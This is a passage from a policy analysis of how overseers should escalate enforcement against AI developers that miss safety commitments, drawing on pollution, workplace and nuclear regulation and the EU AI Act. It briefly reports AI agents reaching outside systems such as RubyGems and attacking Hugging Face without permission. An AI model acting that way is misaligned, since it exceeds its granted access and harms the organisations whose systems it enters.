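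A quick and severe response may have been justified. If outsiders could use a model to attack computer networks, weeks of letters would have been too slow. However, the government had not published any milder steps, a test for when it would skip them, or conditions for restoring access to the models. It could, for instance, have given Anthropic 48 hours to block the method or restrict Fable 5 to vetted customers. Officials may have considered this and rejected it for good reasons, but other developers cannot learn from those reasons without seeing them. The rule was also a poor fit because it was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans too.

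The withdrawal did make the top of the pyramid credible. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request. This is how Braithwaite expects a credible threat to work, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree. But the threat concerns national security, so a developer that leaves a section out of its system card has no reason to think the Commerce Department will take its model away.

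### Six steps for an AI developer

The table sets out a suggested schedule for responding to a failure that is not dangerous enough to need an immediate restriction. The last two columns show how far existing American powers fall short.

| Step | When the overseer would take it | Closest existing power | What triggers that power now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | With the first notice | State investigations and subpoenas | Suspicion that the company broke the law |
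| Closer reporting | The developer misses the correction deadline | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months, under state law | The developer's size |
| Outside evaluation | 15 days after the deadline, or sooner if the facts are in dispute | Yearly audits in Illinois, from 2028 | The developer's size |
| Review before the next release | 30 days after the deadline | Federal vetting for up to 30 days before release | The developer's agreement |
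| Limits on deployment | 60 days after the deadline, or as soon as an evaluation finds serious danger | Export controls, or a court order under general state law | A national security concern, or a successful lawsuit |
| Withdrawal | The developer breaks the limits, or they cannot contain the danger | The same | The same |

None of the powers in the middle of the table depends on a failure, so a developer that ignores a notice reports to the state as often as one that complies. An attorney general who wants to do more has to fine the company, sue it or persuade it to agree. The federal government can make a voluntary request or use export controls. The European Commission has broader powers over models under the AI Act, up to ordering a withdrawal.

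American states could fill much of the gap without the power to ban models. A legislature could require a large developer that misses a correction deadline to report every two weeks and pay for an evaluator the state chooses. Until then, an attorney general could seek the same terms in a settlement. Review before the next release would be harder to win by agreement, but it is probably the most useful step. It places no burden on compliant developers, puts more pressure on the others as their launch approaches, and does not take a working product away from customers.

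Some failures should draw a stronger response from the start. If a developer skips a biological risk test, for example, the overseer should limit deployment on the first day and send its written questions at the same time. The order should state what would end the restriction, such as a credible test result or filters that an outside specialist has failed to break. The overseer can then ease the limits in stages, much as Mythos 5 returned to approved organisations first.

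The last two steps do little once a developer has published a model's weights. For such a developer, the first step would need to be the review before the next release, which the overseer would begin as soon as the developer misses a correction deadline.

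## How past noncompliance should count

When a developer misses another commitment, its overseer has to decide how much weight to give the earlier failures. A compliance history can affect three things, each requiring different evidence.

- **Cure periods.** Suppose a developer corrected one late system card after a notice and then published the next one late too. The notice fixed the card but not the habit, so the overseer could shorten the next deadline or refuse to offer one. Colorado's attorney general will be able to refuse after repeated violations.
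- **Scrutiny.** Past failures help an overseer decide where to look. An unnecessary inspection costs an honest developer some staff time, so a credible complaint is enough to justify one.
- **Fines.** A higher fine punishes a company partly for its past. The overseer should therefore have proved the earlier failure, and the new one should resemble it.

These uses can come apart. A developer with a run of honest mistakes may need closer scrutiny without deserving higher fines.

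### Harrington's two groups

The economist Winston Harrington gave the best-known account of how a record can improve compliance. He wanted to explain a puzzle about American pollution control. As Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* describes it, the EPA rarely pursued the violators it found, and the penalties they could expect were small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied much of the time. The model in Harrington's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988) works as follows:

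1. The regulator places each firm in a lenient group or a strict group. Firms in the strict group face more inspections and higher fines.
2. A firm that an inspector catches breaking the rules moves from the lenient group to the strict one.
3. A firm in the strict group can return to the lenient group by passing inspections.
4. Each firm adds up its costs over many periods and chooses the cheapest way to behave.

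Suppose every new AI model needs a safety test that costs $1 million, and an overseer sorts developers into a lenient group and a strict group. (All figures here are invented.) In the lenient group, the overseer checks one release in five and doesn't fine developers for missing tests. In the strict group, it checks every release and fines the developer $800,000 for a missing test. A developer leaves the strict group after passing five checks in a row.

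| Developer's behaviour | What happens in the long run | Average cost per release |
|---|---|---|
| Always tests | It stays in the lenient group and pays for every test | $1 million |
| Never tests | It stays in the strict group and pays every fine | $0.8 million |
| Tests only in the strict group | It skips five tests, on average, before the overseer catches it, then runs five | $0.5 million |

The developer spends the least by testing only when it is in the strict group, so it tests half of its releases even though the fine is always smaller than the cost of a test. Testing is worthwhile there because it gets the developer back to the lenient group. If the overseer instead checked every release and always charged $800,000, the developer would pay the fines and never test.

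This is a weak result for dangerous failures, because the developer still skips every test while it is in the lenient group. It will test from the start only if being in the strict group is costly in itself. Suppose developers in that group must also pass a government review before each release, and the delay costs them $1.2 million in sales. Testing only in the strict group then costs $1.1 million per release on average, and always testing becomes the cheapest choice.

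Raymond (1999) pointed out in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that Harrington's argument relies heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing what compliance costs them. The argument may fail otherwise, and an AI overseer can only guess at the cost of a test. For *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) ran a laboratory experiment that moved participants between the model's two groups, and found that their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. Heyes and Rickman offer another explanation of the original puzzle, that the EPA tolerated some violations to get better compliance elsewhere.

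### What escalation adds in air pollution law

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) provides the best estimate of what escalation achieves in practice. It covers enforcement of the US Clean Air Act at 107,705 plants in the seven most polluting industrial sectors, using quarterly records from 2007 to 2013. Regulators class each plant as in compliance, a regular violator or a high priority violator. A plant can enter the high priority class through one serious violation or repeated ones, and it leaves only after resolving every outstanding violation. The averages below come from an earlier working paper (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018).

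| Per quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |

One Texas oil refinery entered the high priority class in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak. In 2012 it had another small release, similar to past ones, and regulators doubled the fine because the refinery was in that class. The extra scrutiny lasted until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and it left the class in 2013.

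Worse plants would attract more inspections and fines under any system, so the averages cannot show that escalation works. Blundell and colleagues built a model in which each violating plant decides every quarter whether to invest in pollution control. They used the plants' actual decisions to infer how burdensome investments, fines, inspections and high priority status were to them. In the simplest version, an investment was as burdensome as a $480,000 fine, about 60 times what a high priority violator paid in fines in an average quarter. High priority status alone was as burdensome as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, perhaps because it hurt the plant's reputation. Both figures fit Harrington's idea that firms respond more to the prospect of a long stay in the strict group than to any single fine.

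They then simulated a system without escalation, in which regular and high priority violators paid the same fines and the high priority status imposed no burden of its own. Pollution damage rose by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and keeping damage constant required 519% more in fines.

These large effects come from a simulation, and they depend on how much plants differ. When the working paper assumed that all plants had the same costs, removing escalation raised the damage by only about 21%. When it let costs vary, the increase was 167%, from $1.5 million per plant per quarter to $4.0 million, with a standard error of $1.0 million. A likely reason is that, under escalation, plants that can fix a problem cheaply do so early, and regulators reserve the heavy fines for those that hold out. This partly answers Raymond, since differences between firms seem to make escalation more useful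 in this case.

Making escalation steeper by doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced the damage by less than 3%. But those violators already paid 13 times as much as regular violators, so the result does not show that a threefold increase, like New York's for AI developers, is steep enough.

Escalation also matters less if a regulator can fine violators for the full harm of each violation. In the simulation, such fines cut pollution damage by 13%, but the average fine was about 180 times as high. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the attorney general could not impose a fine anything close to the full harm of a serious AI accident.

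A plant that installs better equipment may stay in compliance for years, but a developer has to test every new model. The nearest equivalent to better equipment is a corrected release process, which an overseer could require before letting the developer leave the strict group.

### How existing rules treat a second violation

Regulators disagree about how long a past failure should count, how similar a later failure must be for the earlier one to count, and how much the earlier one should add to the fine. The table gives the nuclear rule as it stood before a revision in February 2026.

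| Regime | Which earlier failures count | Look-back period | Effect on the next penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Any earlier violation | None stated | The maximum rises from $1 million to $3 million |
| EU competition law | The same or a similar infringement, established by the Commission or a national authority | None stated | An increase of up to 100%, within an overall limit of 10% of turnover |
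| US workplace safety | A substantially similar hazard, with a final order | Five years | Five times the basic penalty for a large employer's first repeat, ten times for its second |
| US nuclear power | Any earlier serious violation | Two years, or the time between the last two inspections if longer | The operator normally has to have found the new violation itself to avoid a penalty |

New York's rule is the crudest. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) bases the penalty on severity but does not specify whether a later violation must resemble the first or whether a court must have ruled on the first. A late report in 2027 could therefore triple the maximum for an unrelated failure in 2035. A developer that left the same section out of three reports could face a total of up to $7 million if a court treated each report as a separate violation.

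Mondaq's *New Commission Guidelines on Fines* explains that in EU competition law, the 2006 guidelines raised the increase in fines for repeat infringement from 50% to as much as 100%. Each earlier infringement justifies an increase, according to the law firm HFW. The overall limit on an EU fine is 10% of turnover (European Commission, 2011). For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, that is $1 billion, while New York's limit of $3 million is 0.03% of turnover.

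The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, has the most carefully defined rule. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, a violation is a repeat only if the employer's earlier citation became final before the new violation. The hazards must also be substantially similar, so breaking the same rule twice is not always enough. An employer that failed to require safety footwear and later failed to require hard hats broke the same protective equipment rule both times, but OSHA would not treat the second violation as a repeat. The earlier violation can have occurred at any of the company's sites and under a different supervisor.

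For employers with 250 or fewer staff, OSHA multiplies the basic penalty by two for the first repeat and five for the second, or by ten if an official explains why that is necessary. The maximum for a repeat is $165,514, ten times the $16,550 maximum for a less serious first violation, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Penalties*. The five-year period for repeats runs from the final order or the final correction date, whichever is later. This period is only agency policy, and a court has called it a guide. OSHA also adjusts penalties separately for an employer's history, and it lengthened the window for that adjustment from three years to five in 2010, while revising penalty rules that had often produced fines it considered too low to deter violations.

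The NRC used an operator's record more cleverly, to decide what else staff should consider when setting a penalty. For an unintentional, moderately serious violation, an operator with no other serious violation in the look-back period paid nothing if it corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly, and the base penalty if it did not. If the operator had an earlier serious violation in that period, staff also considered who had found the new one. If the operator deserved credit for finding it, the outcomes stayed the same. Otherwise it paid the base penalty even after a good correction, and double that after a poor one. Staff had discretion to depart from these results. A revised policy took effect on 27 February 2026, according to an NRC notice (2026). Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) reports that the commissioners had authorised more flexibility in adjusting certain base penalties.

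For AI, the nuclear approach has an advantage over a simple multiplier because it gives a developer with a bad record a strong reason to look for its own failures. It is less useful if the base penalty is small compared with the cost of a test. At least for fines, an overseer could combine it with OSHA's requirement that the earlier and later failures be similar.

Five years is probably too long to keep most AI failures on a developer's record, since the developer may replace its models, staff and release procedures several times in that period. Two years would be more reasonable, but a company that releases one model a year would then have only two releases on its record. The overseer could use two years or the last four major releases, whichever goes back further. It could keep false statements on the record for longer, because they affect whether it should believe the company.

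### Records that are hard to compare

There are too few frontier developers to judge one reliably by comparing its record with the others'. An overseer of thousands of factories can calculate a normal violation rate and single out the plants well above it. With only a handful of AI developers, one unusual month could change the average, so their overseer should judge each company against a fixed standard.

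Frameworks also change their names and structure, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have more than one. If a repeat violation required a breach of the same clause in the same document, a developer could clear its record by reorganising its promises. OSHA's focus on similar hazards would prevent this. The NRC's policy is also useful here, because it treated a violation as repetitive if correcting an earlier one could reasonably have been expected to prevent it. A developer that skipped a biological test under one framework and another under its successor would commit a repeat violation under this standard.

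The companies that disclose the most also tend to have the longest records of noncompliance, so an overseer should not treat an empty record as a good one. American workplace safety policy has moved in the wrong direction. An employer that OSHA had not inspected for five years used to get no penalty reduction for its history. Since July 2025, according to TRSA's *Updated OSHA Penalties and Debt Collection Procedures* (2025), an employer with no inspection history has received the same 20% reduction as one with no serious violations in five years. That may be fair to a small business, but a similar rule for AI would reward developers for avoiding scrutiny.

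### An illustration of weighted scoring

An overseer could reduce some of these problems by weighting failures instead of counting them. In one illustrative scheme, which no regulator uses, a minor failure, such as a late document, scores 1, and a major one, such as a skipped biological test, scores 10. Failures the developer reported itself get half weight, and all scores halve each year.

| Developer | Record | Number of failures | Score |
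|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six minor failures this year, all self-reported | 6 | 6 × 1 × ½ = 3 |
| B | One major failure a year ago, found by outsiders | 1 | 10 × ½ = 5 |
| C | No known failures, but nobody outside has examined it | 0 | 0 |

A simple count makes A look six times as bad as B, while the score ranks B as worse. That seems right, since A is publishing its own small mistakes and B released a model without knowing whether it could help someone make a weapon. But the ranking depends on the weights. If a major failure scored 5, B would have 2.5 points and A would look worse. A would also look worse if self-reported failures counted in full, because it would then have 6 points. An overseer should publish its weights in advance, because it could otherwise choose them to get the ranking it wanted.

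C's zero is the least informative score in the table. The overseer should mark it "not examined" and inspect C before giving it any credit for a clean record.

Counting self-reported failures at half weight also gives developers too little reason to report well-hidden ones. Reporting a skipped biological test adds 5 points, while concealing it adds 1 point on average if outsiders have only a 10% chance of discovering it. At those odds, reporting would add fewer points on average only if a self-reported omission scored less than 1 or a concealed one that was later discovered scored more than 50. Outside audits that raise the chance of discovery above 50% would work better than either change, and they would also give the overseer information about C.

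Nobody knows how quickly an AI developer's old failures stop being informative. Blundell and colleagues' study of air pollution summarised each violating plant's recent record in a score that faded by 10% a quarter, so about 66% of a violation's weight remained after a year. Plants with higher scores tended to have more new violations. If B's points faded at the same rate, it would still have 6.6. Halving the points each year is a guess that developers change faster than factories, and the overseer should revise the rate once it has a few years of data.

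Regulators could use a score like this to decide which developers get an extra inspection or a shorter deadline. They should not set fines based on the score alone, because it combines different kinds of failure and may include unproven ones.

### Allegations nobody has proved

If unproved accusations, such as the Midas Project's against OpenAI, raised fines, a campaign group or competitor could increase a company's penalties by complaining often enough. The company might then pay for failures that never happened.

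Ignoring unproven allegations completely would also be unfair, since companies that admit their mistakes would have worse records than those that contest everything. It would also leave overseers with almost no history to use, because no court or regulator is known to have ruled on any of the late or incomplete AI documents so far. A reasonable compromise is to let a credible allegation prompt questions or an inspection, but not affect fines or decisions about cure periods until the overseer has made a finding.

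The overseer can make a finding of noncompliance without a trial. An OSHA citation becomes final if the employer does not contest it within 15 working days, and a settlement can also produce a final order. An AI overseer could likewise treat an uncontested notice as final. It could also require settlements to specify whether the failure will count in future cases, so that a company cannot pay to end a case and later argue that it had a clean record.

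Contested cases are harder because, under OSHA's rule, a violation that occurs before the earlier citation is final cannot be a repeat. An AI developer under the same rule could spend two years in court and release half a dozen models with the same gap in the meantime, and none of those releases would count as repeats. The NRC's look-back could start when the agency told an operator to correct a problem. Starting from the notice would make more sense for AI, provided that the earlier violation increased a later fine only once the overseer had won the case. This might discourage some companies from defending a reasonable reading of their framework, but the overseer could reduce that risk by waiving the increase if the court found the wording ambiguous.

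### Failures the developer has corrected

If a timely cure erased the violation, as it did under California's old privacy law, a developer could publish every system card two weeks late, after receiving a notice, and still count as a first offender each time. The EPA's Audit Policy avoids this by excluding recent repeat violations from penalty relief.

If corrected failures counted in full, a developer that fixed a problem in three days would have the same record as one that took three months. Developers would then have less reason to fix problems quickly or to admit them.

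If an employer corrects a hazard and it later comes back, OSHA treats the new violation as a repeat and multiplies the penalty. If the employer never corrected the hazard, OSHA instead charges a daily penalty, normally for no more than 30 days. A corrected failure therefore stays on the record, but it leads to a repeat penalty only if something similar happens again.

An AI overseer could apply the same principle by giving a promptly corrected failure half weight in its records. It could restore the full weight if the failure recurred for the same reason, since the earlier correction had evidently not worked. Closer scrutiny could end once the developer had completed its remediation plan and a few more releases had gone out on time. Air pollution regulators similarly remove a plant from high priority status after it resolves its violations. The developer could then return to ordinary treatment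 through its own work, without waiting years for an old failure to expire.

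## How the EU AI Act puts the parts together

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, holds most of the powers that American attorneys general lack. It can question a frontier developer, test its model, request corrections, accept binding commitments, take the model off the market and impose a fine. The EU AI Act calls developers "providers" and places its heaviest duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They have no fixed right to cure a violation, but the Commission has several opportunities to let them correct one.

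### One missing test

Suppose a provider releases such a model in Europe on 1 March 2027, before it has finished testing whether the model can help people make biological weapons. The system card never mentions the test, and a researcher complains to the AI Office. (The case is invented.)

The Commission would probably start with a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission chooses the length of the deadline. The provider must reply and is responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it. In this case, the Commission could ask for dated test records, which would show whether the provider skipped the test, ran it late, or ran it on time and left it out of the card.

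If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* also allows it to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. The AI Office could therefore run the missing test without waiting for the provider.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out how much access the European Commission can demand. Access can cover the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do. It can appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. The provider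 can question an expert's independence but cannot choose or dismiss one, which is better than audits in which the company picks its own auditor.

Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can next request that a provider take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

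The first kind of measure applies only to the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which cover technical documentation, copyright, summaries of training data and the appointment of a European representative. It does not apply to the duties in Article 55 to test for systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission could therefore use it to tell the provider to publish an overdue copyright policy, but not to finish the biological test. The Commission could request strict filters, but only if its own evaluation had raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It could also restrict the model, or move directly towards a fine.

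The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting information, access or measures. In a dialogue about measures, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. In the example, the provider might promise to turn on filters immediately and keep them on until an outside laboratory finishes the test. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

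Otherwise, the Commission can open proceedings for a fine, even if it has not gone through all the earlier steps. It sends the provider its preliminary findings, considers the reply and then decides. It can fine the provider only for an intentional or negligent failure, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### How large the fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

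The same maximum applies to a provider that fails to answer a request for information, gives a misleading answer, ignores a requested measure or refuses access for an evaluation. Some accounts give a lower maximum. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), for example, gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for unanswered requests and refused access. Those numbers match Article 99 of the Act, which applies them to misleading information about AI systems, not to providers of general-purpose models. With a lower maximum, a developer hiding a serious failure could save money by refusing to answer.

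A €300 million fine would also give a developer a stronger reason not to wait until somebody notices. If a test costs €5 million and discovery would bring the full fine, running the test on time is cheaper even when the chance of discovery is only 1.7%. Under California's $1 million limit, a similar test required a chance of at least 83%. But the Commission may well fine a provider far less than the maximum, especially for a first failure.

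### Deadlines and urgent orders

A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and its answer can be up to 50 pages long, plus evidence. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late. It can extend this or any other deadline it sets if the provider gives reasons before the deadline passes, but it must first consider whether the reasons are good enough and whether the delay would harm the investigation. The regulation does not require the Commission to announce an extension, so outsiders may see a long delay without knowing the reason.

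Weeks of correspondence could be too slow for a model that nobody has tested for biological risk. The Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping the model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence appears sufficient at first sight. In the example, the missing test would itself be the apparent violation. The Commission would need some reason to think the danger serious and urgent, but it would not have to prove that the model can help build a weapon.

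The Commission's power to order interim measures may not survive a legal challenge. It comes from a regulation the Commission itself adopted, under articles of the Act that authorise it to set arrangements for evaluations and proceedings. A provider could argue that taking a model off the market is much more than a procedural arrangement. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. It might be safer for the Commission to rely on Article 93 directly, since Article 101 expressly allows fines for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 and does not mention interim orders.

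The Commission can also reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its binding commitments, if the measures it took prove ineffective, if it supplied false or incomplete information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Reopening is not a penalty, and Article 101 does not list a broken commitment among the grounds for a fine. The Commission might therefore have to prove the original violation years after the provider promised to fix it. It could reduce this problem by recording the evidence in the decision that makes the commitments binding.

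The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing or repeated failure, the five years start when the failure ends. Each request for information, demand for access or invitation to a dialogue restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, and time spent in court does not count. A provider therefore gains little by dragging out talks to let the case expire, but the five-year limit also puts almost no pressure on the Commission to act quickly.

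### Steps that work like a cure period

No stage of the procedure guarantees that a timely correction will prevent a fine. The table shows where a provider could still avoid or reduce one.

| Step | What the provider can do | Effect of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Informal or structured dialogue | Fix the problem before the Commission takes a formal step | The Commission may choose to go no further |
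| Request for information | Supply a missing document or explain its absence | The same |
| Requested measures | Carry them out by the Commission's deadline | The provider avoids a fine for ignoring the request, but can still owe one for the original failure |
| Binding commitments | Promise specific steps to reduce a systemic risk | The Commission can end the case without a fine and reopen it later |
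| Preliminary findings | Dispute the findings and correct the failure in the meantime | The failure ends sooner, which can reduce the fine |

Binding commitments are the closest thing in the Act to a cure that cancels the penalty. They are also the hardest to use for paperwork failures, because they have to address a systemic risk. A provider that forgot to publish its copyright policy could only publish it late and hope that the Commission did not pursue the matter.

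A developer cannot count on being allowed to cure a failure, because the Commission may refuse. In practice, though, it can expect the AI Office to hold talks before taking stronger action. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and said that they may intensify now that it has formal powers. But if the AI Office always talks first and always drops the case after a correction, it will have created an unwritten right to cure, with no deadline. It could avoid this by saying publicly which failures it would fine even after a developer had corrected them.

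A provider that ignores a formal request may get a second chance too. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (August 2026) reports that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with another one, after which the company risks a fine. Article 101 does not require a second request before a fine, so the Commission could presumably skip it for a company that had stalled before.

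### Whether the Commission can charge by the day

A daily penalty would suit an overdue test well, but the Commission probably cannot impose one on a provider for failures that concern the model itself. The rules are confusing on this point. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" where it lists the factors for setting an amount, and the implementing regulation refers to such payments in its rules on time limits, but the sentence that gives the Commission its power covers only fines. The other mentions look like drafting errors and would be a weak basis for a penalty that could reach millions of euros.

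The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 package of amendments published in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. If a company that provides one of these systems ignores an order to comply or breaks a binding commitment, it can owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, that is up to about €1.4 million a day, or €41 million over 30 days.

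The AI Office could therefore impose daily penalties on a company that ignored an order to make its chatbot tell users they were talking to a machine. It could not do so if the model behind the chatbot had never been tested for biological risks, although that failure could be much more dangerous. For models, the Commission has to account for any delay in a single fine at the end, when it is too late for the provider to work faster.

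The Omnibus is clearer in other ways. For these AI systems, a decision that finds a violation must, where relevant, order the company to correct it within a "reasonable period". The company must then describe what it has done. Breaking a binding commitment is an explicit ground for a fine, and the AI Office must publish its decisions. Legislators could extend all of these rules to models without having to invent others.

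### The grace year and older models

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. That year was a grace period rather than a cure period. A provider that failed to publish its summary of training data in September 2025 had broken the law, but the Commission could not fine it.

The AI Office promised to be more patient with companies that signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply with the Act. If a signatory did not carry out all of its commitments immediately, the office would treat it as acting in good faith during the first year and help it comply. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. Christoph reports that signatories can also expect "increased trust" from the Commission, while other companies can expect more requests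 for information and more detailed questions.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in Europe, calls supervision during the grace year "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But when the year ended, many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data or none, according to Euractiv. Publishing a summary is one of the Act's simpler duties, so this is mild evidence that a year without penalties does not produce compliance by itself, though some of the missing summaries may have been for models that did not yet have to comply.

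Providers that placed a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 came out earlier in 2025, so they probably qualify. The extra time spares companies from reconstructing old training records in a hurry. The delay does little harm to safety if people have moved on to newer models by 2027, but if a developer keeps an old model on sale, the Commission cannot enforce these duties on that model for two years.

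### Fifteen working days for AI systems

The Act is stricter about deadlines for finished AI systems. National authorities supervise most of these, and the European Commission's *Article 79* covers systems that present a risk. If an authority finds that such a system breaks the rules, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority can set a deadline of up to 15 working days, or less if other EU product law sets a shorter limit, according to the wording Blue Note Logic reproduces in its list of duties under the Act. If the company does not do enough, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the system.

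A company that sells a risky recruitment system has at most 15 working days, or about three weeks, to correct it. The provider of a frontier model gets at least three weeks just to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission sets the deadline for any correction.

Some of this difference is justified. A company can withdraw a recruitment system in a day and its customers can go back to reading applications themselves, whereas a credible biological test may take months and thousands of businesses may depend on the model. But a short maximum can work even when repairs are difficult. Under Article 79, a company that cannot finish in time can take the system off the market. The Commission could similarly give model providers 15 working days to either correct a failure or put interim safeguards in place.

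Article 79 also gives companies only a partial cure right, because meeting the deadline avoids a ban but does not rule out a fine.

### What counts towards a fine

The Act has separate lists of factors to consider when fining model providers, companies responsible for AI systems, and the EU's own institutions. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces part of the list for AI systems, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces part of the list for institutions.

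| Factor | Model providers (Article 101) | AI systems (Article 99) | EU institutions (Article 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, gravity and duration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier infringements | Not mentioned | Only earlier fines for the same infringement or the same conduct | Yes, if similar |
| Whether the organisation reported itself | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authority | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
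| Binding commitments and codes of practice | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

When setting a fine under Article 99, authorities consider whether another authority has already fined the company for the same infringement or the same act, which would usually be a reason to reduce the new fine. Neither provision covers repeat offences, such as a company breaking a rule in 2027 and again in 2029, although an authority could still count the first violation among "all relevant circumstances".

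The Commission could argue that a model provider's repeated failure is more serious than a first one. It already increases fines for repeat infringements of competition law. The provider could reply that legislators mentioned similar past infringements in the article on EU institutions but not in the one on model providers, presumably on purpose. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court has decided between them. The Commission could at least warn providers by publishing guidelines on how it will calculate fines.

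Article 101 also gives a provider no explicit credit for reporting its own failure. The Commission could still reduce the fine because it must consider proportionality, but a developer deciding whether to admit a skipped test cannot count on this. The article's mention of commitments is also ambiguous, because a company that signed the Code of Practice might receive a smaller fine for showing good faith or a larger one for breaking a specific promise.

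### The first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it got them. Mätzler reports that its letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. The Commission had also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. She did not name them. The questions covered how the developers kept people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, and wrote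 to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions.

The letters to developers without a summary resemble the notice at the start of a cure period. They concern a particular missing document, have a deadline and follow an informal approach that failed. The Commission has not published the letters, the deadlines or how many companies responded in time, so the letters do not yet provide public evidence of how well such notices work.

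The companies with the most serious known incidents may not have been among the first to receive formal requests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether either had received a formal request. If neither had, the AI Office was following its own preference for dialogue. The drawback of dialogue is that Article 101 penalises misleading answers to a formal request but does not mention misleading statements in an informal conversation.

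### The dispute over RubyGems

On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's AI agents had reached RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

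It is unclear whether OpenAI had to file a report. Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay and say what they are doing to correct them, but the Act does not fully specify how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious allegations. A report may not have been necessary if OpenAI's account is right, but the case for one is much stronger if the researchers are right.

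OpenAI did report the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to be the most serious of its known incidents. Euractiv suggests the company may be reading the duty to report narrowly. Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, which involved a German-language website. Euractiv says it did not, while Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came without undue delay.

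This resembles the disagreement over OpenAI's risk tiers in California, but the Commission is in a better position to end it. It could state in writing that providers must always report an AI agent reaching an outside organisation's systems without permission, and give them two weeks to report past cases without a penalty for lateness. Some of the reports would be trivial, but the alternative is to learn about incidents from outside researchers, which in this case happened four months late.

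Timing is another difficulty, because OpenAI had the duty to report in May but the Commission could not yet enforce it. The Commission might still be able to fine OpenAI for a failure to report that continued after 2 August, though OpenAI would probably object that its duty, if it ever had one, arose during the grace year.

### OpenAI and Anthropic under scrutiny

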